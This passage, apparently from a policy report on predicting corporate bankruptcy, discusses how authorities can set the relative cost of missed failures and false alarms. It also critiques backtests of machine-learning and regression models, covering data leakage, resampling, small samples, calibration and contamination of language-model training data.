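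They had no such data for the cost of a false alarm. If the bank lends the money to an equally risky borrower who repays, the refusal costs it almost nothing. If it buys government bonds instead, it gives up perhaps 2–4%. They chose 2%, which makes a missed failure, at 70%, 35 times as costly as a false alarm.

So one half of the ratio was measured and the other half was a reasonable guess, and the guess matters more:

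| Share of the loan lost in a default | Forgone margin 1% | Forgone margin 2% | Forgone margin 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 45 | 23 | 11 |
| 70% | 70 | **35** | 18 |
| 83% | 83 | 42 | 21 |

The 2% also looks like a yearly margin. If so, a lender that refuses a sound three-year loan would forgo about 6%, which lowers the ratio to about 12. Including legal fees and the time staff spend chasing bad debts, which the estimate omits, would raise it.

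Using the ratio barely changed their own model. They had built it on 53 bankrupt and 58 healthy firms. Its original cut-off treated the two groups as equally common and the two errors as equally bad, which is equivalent to k = 49 when the real base rate is 2%. Moving to k = 35 therefore made the model flag slightly fewer firms. Missed failures rose from 2 to 4, and false alarms fell from 6 to 4.

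### What later studies cite and assume

Lombardo and colleagues cite two estimates for bankruptcy prediction, one of about 35 and one of between 10 and 50. They explain both by saying that an auditor who declares a company solvent may be liable to creditors and shareholders if it then fails, but the estimate of 35 has nothing to do with auditors.

The range of 10 to 50 comes from auditing research, in Etheridge, Sriram and Hsu's *A comparison of selected artificial neural networks* (2000). It is probably a set of trial values rather than a measurement. Etheridge and Hsu compared the same three types of network again in *Selecting The Appropriate Artificial Neural Network To Minimize Audit Costs* (2007), where they write that the relative cost "cannot be determined with precision", partly because nobody can price the damage to an auditor's reputation. They therefore try ratios from 1 to 50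 and look at how the models' costs change.

That is a sensible approach when the ratio is unknown. The data covered US banks in the late 1980s, with 23 failed and 192 healthy banks held back for testing. The two networks with the lowest overall error rates missed between 13% and 52% of the failing banks, depending on the network and how far ahead it had to predict. The third missed between 0% and 22% but raised more false alarms, and it had the lowest total cost when missed failures were given more weight. Its advantage was statistically significant one and two years before failure but not three years before. The 2000 study had found the same reversal in ranking.

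In *Understanding Financial Distress*, a master's thesis on US listed companies, Koodoruth (2025) compares models assuming that a missed failure costs 5, 10 or 20 times as much as a false alarm. Koodoruth describes regulators as afraid of missed failures and lenders as worried about false alarms. That description of lenders is hard to reconcile with the 1977 estimate, which implies that a lender should accept 35 false alarms to avoid one missed failure.

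Other researchers have asked how high the ratio must be for a model to be worth using. *The Application of Statistical Classification to Business Failure Prediction* puts the minimum at about 10 for discriminant analysis, the technique behind the Z-score, using both historical accounts and simulated data. A lender who believes the ratio is 35 would easily meet that minimum, but an authority with a ratio of 7 would not. *The Impact of Incorporating the Cost of Errors into Bankruptcy Prediction Models* compares a lender's net profit when using a model with its profit from lending to every firm, and finds that using the model is more profitable only under certain conditions.

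### Error costs as profit in a simulated loan market

A bank can also charge a risky borrower more instead of refusing the loan, which the 1977 calculation ignores. Alanis, Chava and Shah (2022), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models to Predict Corporate Bankruptcy*, allow for this with a credit-competition model that they take from Agarwal and Taffler (2008). Eight prediction models each play the part of a bank. Every US listed company in the data wants a one-year loan of the same size, and the whole market is worth $100 million a year. Each bank quotes

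spread = p / (1 − p) × 45% + the spread for the safest borrowers

where p is its model's probability of default and 45% is the assumed loss when a borrower defaults. The formula makes the extra interest from borrowers who survive cover the expected loss on those who don't. A firm with a 1% risk pays about 0.45 points more than the safest borrowers, and one with a 4% risk about 1.9 points more.

Banks compete for each loan, and the one that quotes the lowest interest rate wins it. If a bank's model overestimates a sound firm's risk, the bank loses the customer to a rival, along with the interest. If the model underestimates a failing firm's risk, the bank wins the customer and loses 45% of the loan. Both errors affect the bank's profit, so nobody has to choose a ratio between their costs.

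These are the results for five of the eight banks over 1990–2019:

| Model | Share of loans | Default rate of its loans | Yearly profit | Return on assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival random forest | 61.6% | 2.35% | $3.08 million | 5.07% |
| Five-layer neural network | 20.5% | 2.19% | $1.06 million | 5.03% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 3.7% | 2.02% | $0.20 million | 5.68% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.3% | 2.21% | $0.12 million | 5.44% |
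| Ridge regression | 1.8% | 1.77% | $0.12 million | 6.25% |

The survival random forest, a variant that also accounts for when firms fail, earned by far the most, although the boosted trees had a higher AUC. Alanis and colleagues conclude that the survival random forest is promising for practical use.

That conclusion seems too generous. Across all eight banks, 2.27% of the loans defaulted, so the survival forest's borrowers were slightly worse than average. The forest earned more because its price was the lowest most of the time. The profit figure also leaves out the cost of funding, although it subtracts default losses. The forest's interest income is about 6% of the money it lent, which looks more like a full interest rate than a margin. If the banks had to pay 5% for their funds, almost all of the forest's profit would disappear.

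The same uncertainty affects the cost ratio implied by the simulation. A default costs 45% of the loan and a good loan brings in about 6%, so k is about 7.5. Subtracting a 5% funding cost reduces the income from a good loan to about 1% and raises k to about 45. The lender's ratio again depends mostly on what the bank would otherwise have done with the money.

More important for an official, every company in this market gets its loan, so a false alarm moves a customer from one bank to another. This hurts the first bank but costs the economy very little.

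### What belongs in a public authority's account

A ratio for a ministry or supervisor needs different entries. Some of the lender's costs drop out because they are somebody else's gain, like the lost customer. The same goes for much of what an auditor pays in damages after a missed failure, since the money goes to the investors who sued. Other costs that no lender would count come in:

| Entry | Effect on k | Complication |
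|---|---|---|
| Creditors' losses | Raises it | A bank that gets out early may only shift the loss to suppliers |
| Workers' losses | Raises it | The loss depends on how soon people find other work |
| Contagion to suppliers and customers | Raises it | Probably concentrated in a few large failures |
| Staff time | Lowers it | Every flag uses it, right or wrong |
| Harm to a healthy firm whose flag becomes known | Lowers it | Depends on who sees the list |

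*An Ensemble Model Minimising Misjudgment Cost* (Yuan, Abedin and Hajek, 2025) lists the harms of a false alarm as costly interventions, a damaged reputation and lost investor confidence. None of the ratios above includes workers' losses or contagion, so an authority that adopts the ratio of 35 leaves out much of the harm it acts to prevent.

The public ratio is not necessarily higher. Each entry also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted, and research on accounting fraud shows one way to handle this. Beneish and Vorst's *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (2021) compares seven fraud-prediction models by weighing the benefit of each fraud caught against the cost of each false alarm, with separate estimates for auditors, investors and regulators.

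A single ratio may also be too crude when firms differ greatly in size. Lombardo and colleagues tested a similar problem with simulated data on customers who cancel a subscription. Weighting error counts by an average cost worked well unless 2% or fewer of the customers brought in 60% or more of the revenue. In that case, the total cost depended on whether the model classified those few customers correctly. Where a few employers dominate a region, an authority would do better to set separate ratios for large and small firms.

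### A missed failure costs only what a warning could have saved

When a bank refuses a loan to a firm that later fails, it saves the full 70%. The ratio of 35 therefore assumes a remedy that always works. If the remedy worked only one time in five, the ratio would be 0.2 × 0.70 / 0.02 = 7.

Public remedies, such as advice, a payment plan for taxes or an introduction to a mediator, are nearer to that second case. The earlier example of a €2,000 visit already allowed for help that often fails. With a term added for the harm that a flag does to a healthy firm, the ratio is

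k = (e × L − c) / (c + h)

where L is the loss from a failure, e the share of failures that a timely visit prevents, c the cost of a visit and h the average harm to a healthy firm from being flagged. Lombardo and colleagues use the same reasoning for their departing customers, with a 25% chance that an offer persuades someone to stay.

With the same €100,000 loss as before, the ratio falls quickly as the remedy gets weaker:

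| Share of failures a visit prevents | k if a flag does no harm | k if a flag costs a healthy firm €1,000 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 16 |
| 20% | 9 | 6 |
| 10% | 4 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

At 2%, the visit barely covers its cost even at a firm that is certain to fail, so no model could justify the programme, however accurate it is. An authority can't calculate its cost ratio without knowing e, even if it has estimated every loss precisely.

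### Whether a warning can cause the failure it predicts

The harm h could be much larger than an awkward visit if a flag makes lenders and suppliers withdraw. Auditors have worried about this for decades. Under US auditing standards, an auditor who believes that a client will fail within a year must say so in the audit report. This statement is usually called a going-concern opinion. Etheridge and Hsu describe how it could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which creditors refuse to extend credit, other sources of capital disappear, and the company fails partly because of the warning. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't test it.

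Evidence that going-concern opinions predict bankruptcy doesn't show whether they help cause it. Hopwood, McKeown and Mutchler found in 1989 and 1994 that these and other qualified opinions improved forecasts based on financial ratios. That could be because the warnings brought companies down, or because the warnings were harmless and auditors knew things about their clients that the ratios don't show.

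Auditors' reluctance to issue warnings makes the comparison even harder. Kida argued in 1980 that auditors often recognise a client's problems but, for other reasons, don't issue a qualified opinion. If they warn only in the worst cases, warned firms will fail more often than unwarned firms with similar accounts, even if the warning itself has no effect. A convincing test would compare companies in equally poor health, some of which received a warning for an unrelated reason, such as having a stricter auditor.

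Even a small effect would matter. If a flag raised a healthy firm's chance of failing by one percentage point, and a failure caused a €100,000 loss, the average cost of a false alarm would rise by €1,000. The right-hand column of the table above shows the result. If visits prevent one failure in five, k drops from 9 to 6. This is just below the break-even ratio of 6.1 for the invented model from the start of this report, so the model would go from useful to slightly harmful.

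The error would also be hard to see in the model's record. If a healthy firm fails because the model flagged it, the failure counts as a correct prediction and raises the model's precision.

How much the worry about auditors applies here depends on who learns of the flag. An audit report is public, while a ministry can keep its list private and telephone the owner. A central bank's rating falls in between, because a loan is less attractive for a bank to hold if its grade is too poor for it to serve as collateral. An authority whose flags reach lenders should include a figure for h, even a rough one, rather than assume it is zero.

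### Choosing a model when the ratio is uncertain

Few authorities will be able to defend a single value of k, but most could defend a range. They can get one by putting a low and a high value on each entry. Suppose officials believe that a failure costs between €50,000 and €200,000, that a €2,000 visit prevents between 10% and 30% of failures, and that a flag costs a healthy firm between nothing and €1,000. The least favourable combination gives k = 1 and the most favourable gives k = 29.

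When officials can't price the entries at all, Lombardo and colleagues suggest asking them to rank a few simple outcomes. Take 1,000 firms, 50 of which will fail:

- Would they rather catch all 50 failures and raise 570 false alarms than flag nobody? If so, 50 missed failures are worse than 570 false alarms, and k is above 11.4.
- Would they rather miss 30 failures and raise 570 false alarms than flag all 1,000 firms? If so, 30 missed failures are less bad than 380 extra false alarms, and k is below 12.7.

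The paper attributes its lower limit to a different comparison, but the algebra gives this one. The range depends on the assumption that the hypothetical models get 60% of cases wrong, so its precision is suspect. If they got 50% wrong, the same two answers would put k between 9.5 and 19. The first question is still a good one to put to a minister because it is directly about how many wasted visits a rescue is worth, but few people will have a reliable intuition about the second.

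The next step is to check whether the decision changes within the range. In the Chinese test, logistic regression was the best model at cost ratios up to about 29, but below 13.7 flagging no companies cost less than using any model. Officials with a range of 1 to 29 should therefore choose logistic regression if they use one of these models, but the test doesn't settle whether they should use one at all. They would learn more from a trial of how well the visits work than from another comparison of algorithms.

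An authority that took the range of 10 to 50 from the auditing literature would have a different problem, because the best option changes twice within it. It can then ask how much it would lose by choosing wrongly. This table shows each option's cost above that of the best one, in units of one false alarm:

| k | Flag nobody | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 133 | 183 |
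| 20 | 227 | 0 | 24 |
| 35 | 783 | 15 | 0 |
| 50 | 1,362 | 55 | 0 |

In a test of 3,884 companies, logistic regression was never more than 133 false alarms worse than the best choice. Flagging no companies could fall short of the best choice by ten times as much. An authority that wants to limit its worst mistake should choose logistic regression.

Averaging over the range gives a less decisive answer. Total cost rises linearly with k, so the average cost depends only on the average ratio. If every value from 10 to 50 is equally likely, that average is 30, where logistic regression costs 943 and the support vector machine 941. The difference is equivalent to only two false alarms, so the authority could reasonably choose the model its staff find easier to check.

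As in the earlier comparison, each model's threshold stays fixed here. A proper test would reset it for every ratio in the range.

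## Backtests that compare models on past failures

The error counts for the Chinese companies came from a *backtest*, in which researchers apply a model to past firms whose outcomes they already know and compare its scores with those outcomes. Machine learning outperforms logistic regression in most recent backtests, but a test's set-up can produce part of that advantage, and readers cannot tell this from the headline AUC.

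### Random forests for European companies

The most relevant recent comparison for a supervisor is Nocciola and Scaglioni's European Central Bank working paper of August 2026. They sampled 10,000 non-financial companies from Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts, in proportion to the size of each euro-area country and sector. They trained a random forest and a logistic regression on data up to the end of 2019, then predicted defaults in each of the next four quarters without updating the companies' figures after that date.

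Besides the AUC, they report average precision and the Brier score. *Average precision* is precision averaged over all levels of recall, so it falls when false alarms far outnumber the defaults caught. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so a lower score is better.

| Quarters ahead | AUC, forest | AUC, logistic | Average precision, forest | Average precision, logistic | Brier, forest | Brier, logistic |
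|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.797 | 0.756 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.703 | 0.607 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.962 | 0.896 | 0.608 | 0.502 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 0.547 | 0.443 | 0.024 | 0.027 |

The forest performs best in every comparison. Four quarters ahead, the tenth of firms it scored as riskiest defaulted at 7.8 times the average rate, compared with 6.9 times for logistic regression. An office that can review one firm in ten would therefore catch 78% of all defaults (its recall) with the forest and 69% with logistic regression. If 500 of 10,000 firms defaulted, the forest would find about 47 more of them for the same number of reviews.

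The results for the nearest quarters are probably too good. The forest relies most on financial expenses and cash, which also define default in this paper. Nocciola and Scaglioni use only earlier values of these inputs so that the model can't just recompute the definition. But when a company files accounts once a year, they carry the latest filing forward or interpolate to fill the gaps. Such a company's default status for March 2020 may rest largely on the same accounts as its inputs for December 2019. This overlap would help explain why average precision falls from 0.80 to 0.55, although any forecast gets worse with distance. The four-quarter row is the safest to quote, because by then most companies have new accounts.

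The software also warned that the logistic regression's fitting procedure had not converged at some horizons, so a better-fitted regression might narrow the gap. The firm-level test has only one starting date, just before the pandemic.

The paper also shows why a regulator should ignore results on the training data. The forest's Brier score on that data was 0.015, against 0.034 for logistic regression. One quarter into the test period, the forest scored 0.015 and logistic regression 0.016. Nocciola and Scaglioni cite a similar finding by Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, whose machine-learning models fitted past banking crises well but struggled against logistic regression in predicting new ones.

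### Invoices between Korean companies

*DefaultGNN* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for warning signs in a company's trading partners. It uses electronic tax invoices from 2018 to 2023, covering up to 985,320 Korean firms a year, of which between 0.8% and 1.5% defaulted within the following year. The model is a graph neural network, which scores a firm partly on the characteristics of its trading partners and their partners. One network covers customers, who may not pay, and a second covers suppliers, who may not deliver. Larger trading relationships count for more.

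For the main comparison they split each year's firms at random, with 70% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. These are the AUCs for 2021, converted from the Gini coefficients in the paper:

| Model | All firms | Firms with no earlier default |
|---|---|---|
| DefaultGNN | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Best rival network model | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression on firm attributes | 0.70 | 0.65 |
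| XGBoost (boosted trees) on firm attributes | 0.69 | 0.60 |

DefaultGNN came first in all six years. The paper's p-value of 0.016 adds nothing to that result, since it is the smallest value a one-sided test of this kind can give with six years. New information helped more than a new algorithm did. XGBoost was no better than logistic regression on the same attributes, while every network model beat both. None of the models had financial statements, so the comparison can't show whether invoices are more useful than accounts.

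Kim and colleagues also ran two out-of-time tests on firms with no earlier default. After training on 2018 data alone, DefaultGNN still performed strongly up to five years later, while the performance of XGBoost and a simpler graph network fell much more. After training on 2018, 2019 and 2020 in turn, DefaultGNN came close to or exceeded its same-year results for 2021–2023. This is good evidence that the ranking holds up when conditions change, because the default rate almost doubled between 2021 and 2022. However, the tests did not include logistic regression, which had beaten XGBoost among firms with no earlier default in five of the six same-year comparisons.

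A credit rating agency, Techfin Ratings, then helped test whether the scores improve its existing model, which does use financial data. Combining the two raised the share of companies that a lender could approve from 51.57% to 58.52%, or about 81,000 more companies out of 1.17 million, while the default rate among approved companies stayed at 0.41%. However, the test data start in 2018 and DefaultGNN was trained on data from 2018–2020, so the test and training periods overlap even if the firms were new to the model.

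### Two studies of the same Taiwanese companies

Many academic comparisons use a public data set of 6,819 Taiwanese company records from 1999 to 2009, of which 220 are bankrupt. Ampomah, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Bankruptcy Prediction via Hybrid Resampling and Stacking Ensemble Techniques*, tried 45 combinations of model and resampling method on it, testing each on a random fifth of the records. Their percentages imply that the test set held 51 bankrupt and 1,313 healthy companies, so the results convert back into counts:

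| Model | Failures caught, of 51 | False alarms, of 1,313 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram-based boosted trees | 38 | 100 | 0.941 |
| Gated recurrent unit (a neural network) | 44 | 209 | 0.943 |
| Simple recurrent neural network | 44 | 194 | 0.939 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 45 | 229 | 0.939 |
| Five boosted-tree models combined by a neural network | 37 | 80 | 0.927 |

Ampomah and colleagues name the gated recurrent unit as the best single model and conclude that neural networks are better at detecting bankrupt firms. The counts don't support either claim very well. The simple recurrent network detected as many failures as the gated recurrent unit, with 15 fewer false alarms. The boosted trees ranked the companies almost exactly as well as the gated recurrent unit, which detected six more failures but raised 109 more false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the boosted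 trees might have had the same effect.

In *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Minority-Class Financial Distress Prediction*, Sehgal and Bhatti (2026) used the same data and also held back a fifth of it for testing. Their XGBoost model reached a recall of 83% and a precision of 71%. In Ampomah and colleagues' tests, XGBoost had a recall of 53–73%, and the counts imply a precision of 27–42%. Moving the threshold can't explain both the better recall and the much better precision. Sehgal and Bhatti also give the base rate as 1.8% when it is 3.2%, and label their AUC curves "illustrative". A regulator should ask for the code and rerun it before relying on either set of figures.

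### What earlier comparisons found

Alanis and colleagues ran the longest of these backtests. Their data contain 131,261 yearly records of US listed companies and 2,585 bankruptcies from 1969 to 2019 (the abstract wrongly dates them all to 1990–2019). For each test year from 1990 on, they trained the models on all data up to three years earlier and used the two years in between to choose settings. The test years contain 1,997 bankruptcies.

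With all predictors, the two boosted-tree models had an AUC of 0.915, a random forest 0.909, and the two neural networks 0.890 and 0.886. The choice of data mattered more than the choice among these methods. XGBoost scored 0.837 with only industry and "distance to default", a measure of how far a company's assets are from falling below its debts. Adding accounting ratios raised this to 0.907, and adding share-price data raised it to 0.916. Industry-wide and economic variables then made no real difference. AUCs also remained high in the crises of 1999–2001 (0.908) and 2007–2009 (0.913).

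Two results are reasons for caution about the ranking. The survival random forest ranked sixth of the eight models over 1990–2019, but first, with an AUC of 0.969, in a test on 2000–2019 that used a shorter training history. In the same later test, LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors, had an AUC of 0.472, which is worse than random guessing. Its score stayed the same whichever text measure was added, so it had probably dropped every predictor. Outperforming LASSO in this test is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts well.

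In *Corporate default forecasting with machine learning* (2019), Moscatelli, Narizzano and colleagues at the Bank of Italy found that machine learning offered substantial gains over logistic regression when the models had only financial indicators. The advantage shrank when they added central Credit Register data on how firms were repaying their loans, and it became negligible when the data set was small. So a central bank with a good credit register has less to gain from machine learning than a ministry that has only annual accounts.

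*Predicting bank distress in the UK with machine learning*, a Bank of England study by Suss and Treitel (2019), covers banks, but its method can also be applied to other companies. Suss and Treitel predicted, a year ahead, whether supervisors would rate a bank as high risk, using 3,181 quarterly observations of 170 banks from 2006 to 2012. Of the six methods they compared, a random forest had the best AUC and Brier score. They also varied how heavily missed cases counted relative to false alarms, and the forest's lead grew as missed cases counted for more. According to Finadium's *BoE research*, they used thresholds of 50% and 25%, which correspond to counting a missed case equally with a false alarm and three times as heavily. Both weights are low for company failure. Supervisors had also rated 57% of the observations as high risk, so the study provides little evidence of how well the methods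 find rare failures.

| Firms tested | Horizon | Test firms | AUC, best regression | AUC, best machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-area companies | 4 quarters | Later than the training data | 0.877 | 0.948 |
| Korean companies, 2021 | 1 year | Random fifth of the same year | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| US listed companies, 1990–2019 | 1 year | Later than the training data | 0.852 | 0.915 |

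The rows use different definitions of failure and different information, so a higher AUC in one row doesn't mean a better model.

### Random splits that mix years

Splitting records at random lets information from the test set into the training set. Suppose each company contributes three yearly records and a researcher puts a random 80% of all records into training. For any test record, the chance that the same company's other two records are also in the test set is only 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so 96% of test records have at least one record from the same company in training. If the company fails soon after the third year, all three records may carry the label "fails".

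When the same company appears in both the training and test data, a random forest can identify it by its unusual combination of size, sector and margins and repeat its training label. This leak raises scores and biases the comparison towards machine learning, because a logistic regression with a dozen weights mostly can't memorise companies this way.

Even after repeated companies are removed, a random split can hide forecasting errors, because firms in the same year share the same economy. In the Korean data, 0.89% of firms from 2018 to 2021 defaulted within the following year. A model that predicted the same rate for the 930,853 firms of 2022 would have forecast about 8,300 defaults, but there were 13,718. If a researcher had pooled all five years and split them at random, the training and test sets would both have had a default rate of about 1.01%, and the test would not have revealed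 the shortfall.

Suss and Treitel put no bank or quarter in both the training and test data, and warn that allowing either to overlap gives overly optimistic results. But their training data could still include quarters later than those they tested on, and a supervisor making a real forecast would not have that later data. Nocciola and Scaglioni kept companies separate and preserved time order when they chose their model's settings. The public Taiwanese file doesn't include the year of each record, so nobody can run an out-of-time test on it.

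### Resampling before splitting

When failures are rare, developers often add artificial ones. The usual method, SMOTE, takes a failing firm and one of its nearest failing neighbours and creates an artificial firm at a random point on the line between them. Both Taiwanese studies correctly split the data first and then applied SMOTE only to the training data.

Balancing the same data before splitting off a test set would distort the test. Matching the number of bankrupt companies (220) to the number of healthy ones (6,599) takes 6,379 artificial bankruptcies, or 29 for each real one. A random fifth of the enlarged data would then contain about 1,320 bankruptcies, only 44 of them real. Each real bankruptcy would also have about 23 artificial offshoots in the training data, so a flexible model would be tested on many near-copies of its training cases.

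Oversampling before splitting the data inflates precision even if the model learns nothing from the near-copies. The boosted trees in the first Taiwanese study caught 38 of 51 failures and flagged 100 of 1,313 healthy companies, so their precision was 28%. At the same error rates, precision would be 91% on a test set that oversampling had made half bankrupt.

Variable selection can leak information from the test set in the same way. Ampomah and colleagues cut 95 ratios to 23 before they resampled. If they used all 6,819 records for this step, data from the test companies influenced which ratios they kept. The effect is probably much smaller than that of misplaced resampling, but a reviewer should still ask which records were used.

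### One survivor for every failure

Older studies often matched each failed firm with one survivor of similar size from the same industry, as Altman did in 1968. The practice continues. Ampomah and colleagues list a 2023 study with 133 bankrupt and 133 healthy firms. A model trained on a sample in which half the firms fail will overstate the risk of failure in populations where fewer do. The accounting researcher Mark Zmijewski analysed this bias in 1984.

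Suppose a model catches 90% of failures and raises alarms over 10% of survivors. In the matched sample of 266 firms, half of which failed, it catches about 120 failures and raises 13 false alarms, so its precision is 90%. Among 1,000 ordinary firms of which 20 fail, it catches 18 and raises 98 false alarms, so its precision is 16%. The model's scores also need to be corrected for the 2% base rate. A score of 50% from the matched sample then means a risk of 2%, and a score of 90% means about 16%.

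The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so the share of failed firms in the sample wouldn't bias it if the researchers had picked the surviving firms at random. But they matched the survivors to the failed firms, and a model can't learn that small firms fail more often from a sample in which failed and surviving firms are the same size. Alanis and colleagues found that the three most important predictors were a company's relative size, its share return and the volatility of its shares.

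Other selection rules distort the sample less visibly. Nocciola and Scaglioni include only companies with at least five years of data, which leaves out those that fail young. They acknowledge that such samples contain too many survivors and that they haven't corrected for it. When a real forecast is made, nobody knows which young companies will last long enough to qualify.

### Accounts published after the prediction date

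Nocciola and Scaglioni date a company's accounts by the day they describe rather than the day the company publishes them. If a company publishes its accounts for 31 December 2019 six months later, a supervisor could not have used them until the end of June 2020, when two of the four forecast quarters were already over.

The paper's own results give an idea of how much reporting delays reduce precision. With a six-month delay, a supervisor who wants one quarter's warning has to use accounts that will be three quarters old when the outcome occurs. The forest's average precision was 0.80 one quarter ahead and 0.61 three quarters ahead, while logistic regression's fell from 0.76 to 0.50. The true loss may be larger, since companies in trouble often publish their accounts late.

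Alanis and colleagues avoid the problem by using only accounts for financial years that ended at least six months before the forecast year begins. For example, if a company's financial year matches the calendar year, they would use its 2017 accounts to predict whether it fails in 2019.

Filling gaps in the data can also leak future information into a backtest. Suppose a company's cash flow was €100,000 in its 2018 accounts and −€60,000 in its 2019 accounts. A straight line between the two year-ends gives €20,000 for June 2019. A model predicting from June 2019 would then be using a figure that reflects a collapse first reported in accounts drawn up in 2020. Nocciola and Scaglioni interpolate missing income and cash-flow items in this way, mostly with a curve instead of a straight line. They compute changes and lags from past values only, but that doesn't prevent the leak if the past values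 already contain later information.

### Too few failures to rank models

The boosted trees' recall of 38 out of 51 is 74.5%. If the researchers had drawn another 51 failing companies from the same population, the figure would have come out differently. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of failures)

which here gives 1.96 × √(0.745 × 0.255 / 51), or about 12 percentage points either way. The model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 86%. The number of healthy companies in the test doesn't help, because recall depends only on the failures:

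| Failures in the test | Margin for a recall of about 75% |
|---|---|
| 51 (Taiwanese test set) | ±12 points |
| 288 | ±5 points |
| 1,559 (Korean test set for 2021) | ±2 points |
| 1,997 (US test years) | ±2 points |

The AUC has the same weakness. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.943 from a sample with 51 failures has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, and the AUCs of all five models in the Taiwanese table fall within that range.

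Testing two models on the same companies allows a more precise comparison, because only the failures that one caught and the other missed can show which is better. The gated recurrent unit caught six more failures than the boosted trees. If it caught all 38 that the trees caught plus six others, a split that uneven would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If it caught eight that the trees missed and missed two that they caught, the figure is 11%. The published totals fit both cases, so a regulator should ask for the results for each company.

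Picking the best of many models adds a further bias. If 45 models all had a true recall of 80% and each was tested on a separate set of 51 failures, the best would score about 92%. The effect is smaller when all the models are tested on the same companies, but the best of 45 will still usually look better than it is. Choosing the model on one set of years and reporting its performance on another avoids this bias. Alanis and colleagues did this when they chose their models' settings.

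### Checking the probabilities

The threshold rule requires accurate probabilities, but many backtests never check whether they are accurate. Alanis et al. and Kim et al. report how well their models rank firms but not how well calibrated the scores are, even though the loan-market simulation in Alanis et al. depends on calibration.

A direct check groups firms by predicted risk and counts the failures in each group. For a supervisor with a cost ratio of 10, the group that matters has a predicted risk of about 9%. Among 1,000 such firms, the supervisor should expect 90 failures, give or take 18. Among 100 firms, it should expect 9, give or take 6, a range too wide to distinguish a true risk of 9% from one of 5% or 14%. Failures also cluster in bad years, so the real margins are wider.

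A low Brier score can involve no skill when few firms fail. Where 1% of firms fail, giving every firm a risk of 1% scores 0.0099. Where 5% fail, giving every firm a risk of 5% scores 0.0475. At four quarters, Nocciola and Scaglioni's forest scored 0.024 and their logistic regression 0.027. If about 5% of the test firms defaulted, both models removed nearly half of the constant forecast's error, and the difference between them was small.

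They also compared predicted and actual default rates for all firms together. In forecasts from four starting dates in 2021, the forest was typically wrong by 0.25 percentage points and logistic regression by 0.31. This comparison is useful for stress tests, which require totals, but less useful for deciding which firms to flag, because a model can predict the total correctly while overstating the risk of small firms and understating that of large ones.

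Developers can calibrate scores after training. Nocciola and Scaglioni use isotonic regression, which replaces scores with observed default rates while keeping firms in order. However, Dam and colleagues tested calibration on the Taiwanese data and found that the predicted probabilities stayed within a narrow range. They recommend also using the error costs to set the threshold.

### Language models trained after the failures

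A language model's training text may include news reports about the companies in a backtest. If a model trained in 2025 is tested on a company's 2016 accounts, its training text may include reports that the company collapsed in 2018. This is the usual kind of leakage, except that the developer can't see or delete the leaked information.

Suppose a test contains 50 failures, 20 of which made the news, and the model can detect 60% of failures from accounts alone. If it recognises all 20 well-known cases from news coverage in its training data, it will detect 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 38 failures, and its measured recall will be 76%. In use, its recall would fall to 60%, because its training data cannot include coverage of failures that haven't happened yet.

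There is little direct evidence on how much contamination matters for predicting corporate failure. The 2026 comparisons above didn't use language models as predictors. Alanis and colleagues used a language model, FinBERT, to rate the sentences in annual reports as positive or negative, but didn't test for contamination. It could hardly have affected their results, since all seven text measures together raised XGBoost's AUC only from 0.929 to 0.933. The risk of contamination is much greater when a general chatbot is given a company's name and accounts and asked for a probability of failure.

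A regulator can ask for three checks on whether a model is drawing on information about the test firms from its training data. The most reliable is to test only on failures after the training data end, although a year or two may bring too few of them. The developer can also remove names and other identifying details and see whether performance drops, but a large company's figures may be enough to identify it. The easiest check is to give the model only each firm's name and the year, with no accounts. If it still ranks failing firms above survivors much better than their industry and size would allow, it is probably using information about them from its training data.

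### Why a good backtest doesn't show that flags help

A sound backtest can show that a model ranked past firms well and that its probabilities matched past failure rates, but not what would have happened if someone had acted on its flags, because nobody did in the test. Two ministries could have identical backtests even if one rescues a fifth of the failing firms it visits and the other rescues none.

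Visiting the riskiest firms doesn't necessarily prevent the most failures. Suppose firms in one group have a 60% risk of failing but are in such poor shape that a visit saves only 2% of those that would fail. A hundred visits then prevent 1.2 failures. In another group the risk is 15% and a visit saves 30% of those that would fail, so a hundred visits prevent 4.5. A backtest would score a model higher for ranking the first group above the second.

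Acting on flags also changes the record that later backtests use. The invented model from the first section flagged 100 firms, of which 14 failed. If visits saved one in five of those 14, about 11 would fail, and precision would drop from 14% to 11% because the programme worked. An analyst using only the record would count the rescued firms as false alarms. To measure the benefit, a ministry has to compare flagged firms that received help with similar flagged firms that didn't.

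## Experiments on how much past data to learn from

Alanis and colleagues trained their bankruptcy models on data going back to 1969. Rech and colleagues got their best forecasts of 2023 distress among Chinese companies by training on only two years of data, 2021 and 2022. Both choices may be right, because the best training window depends on how many companies fail each year and how fast old failures stop resembling new ones. But the Chinese result comes from a single test year with 51 distressed companies, and when the researchers repeated the experiment on two other years, no single window was best.

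### Changes in the mix, the base rate and the relation

A model goes out of date in different ways, and they call for different repairs. Take 1,000 invented firms, of which 20 fail in a normal year. The failures can rise to 30 in at least three ways:

| | Sound firms | Heavily indebted | Short of cash | Failures | What the old model needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 800 at 1% | 100 at 8% | 100 at 4% | 20 | |
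| The mix changes | 600 at 1% | 200 at 8% | 200 at 4% | 30 | Nothing |
| Every risk rises by half | 800 at 1.5% | 100 at 12% | 100 at 6% | 30 | Recalibration |
| The relation changes | 800 at 1% | 100 at 8% | 100 at 14% | 30 | Retraining |

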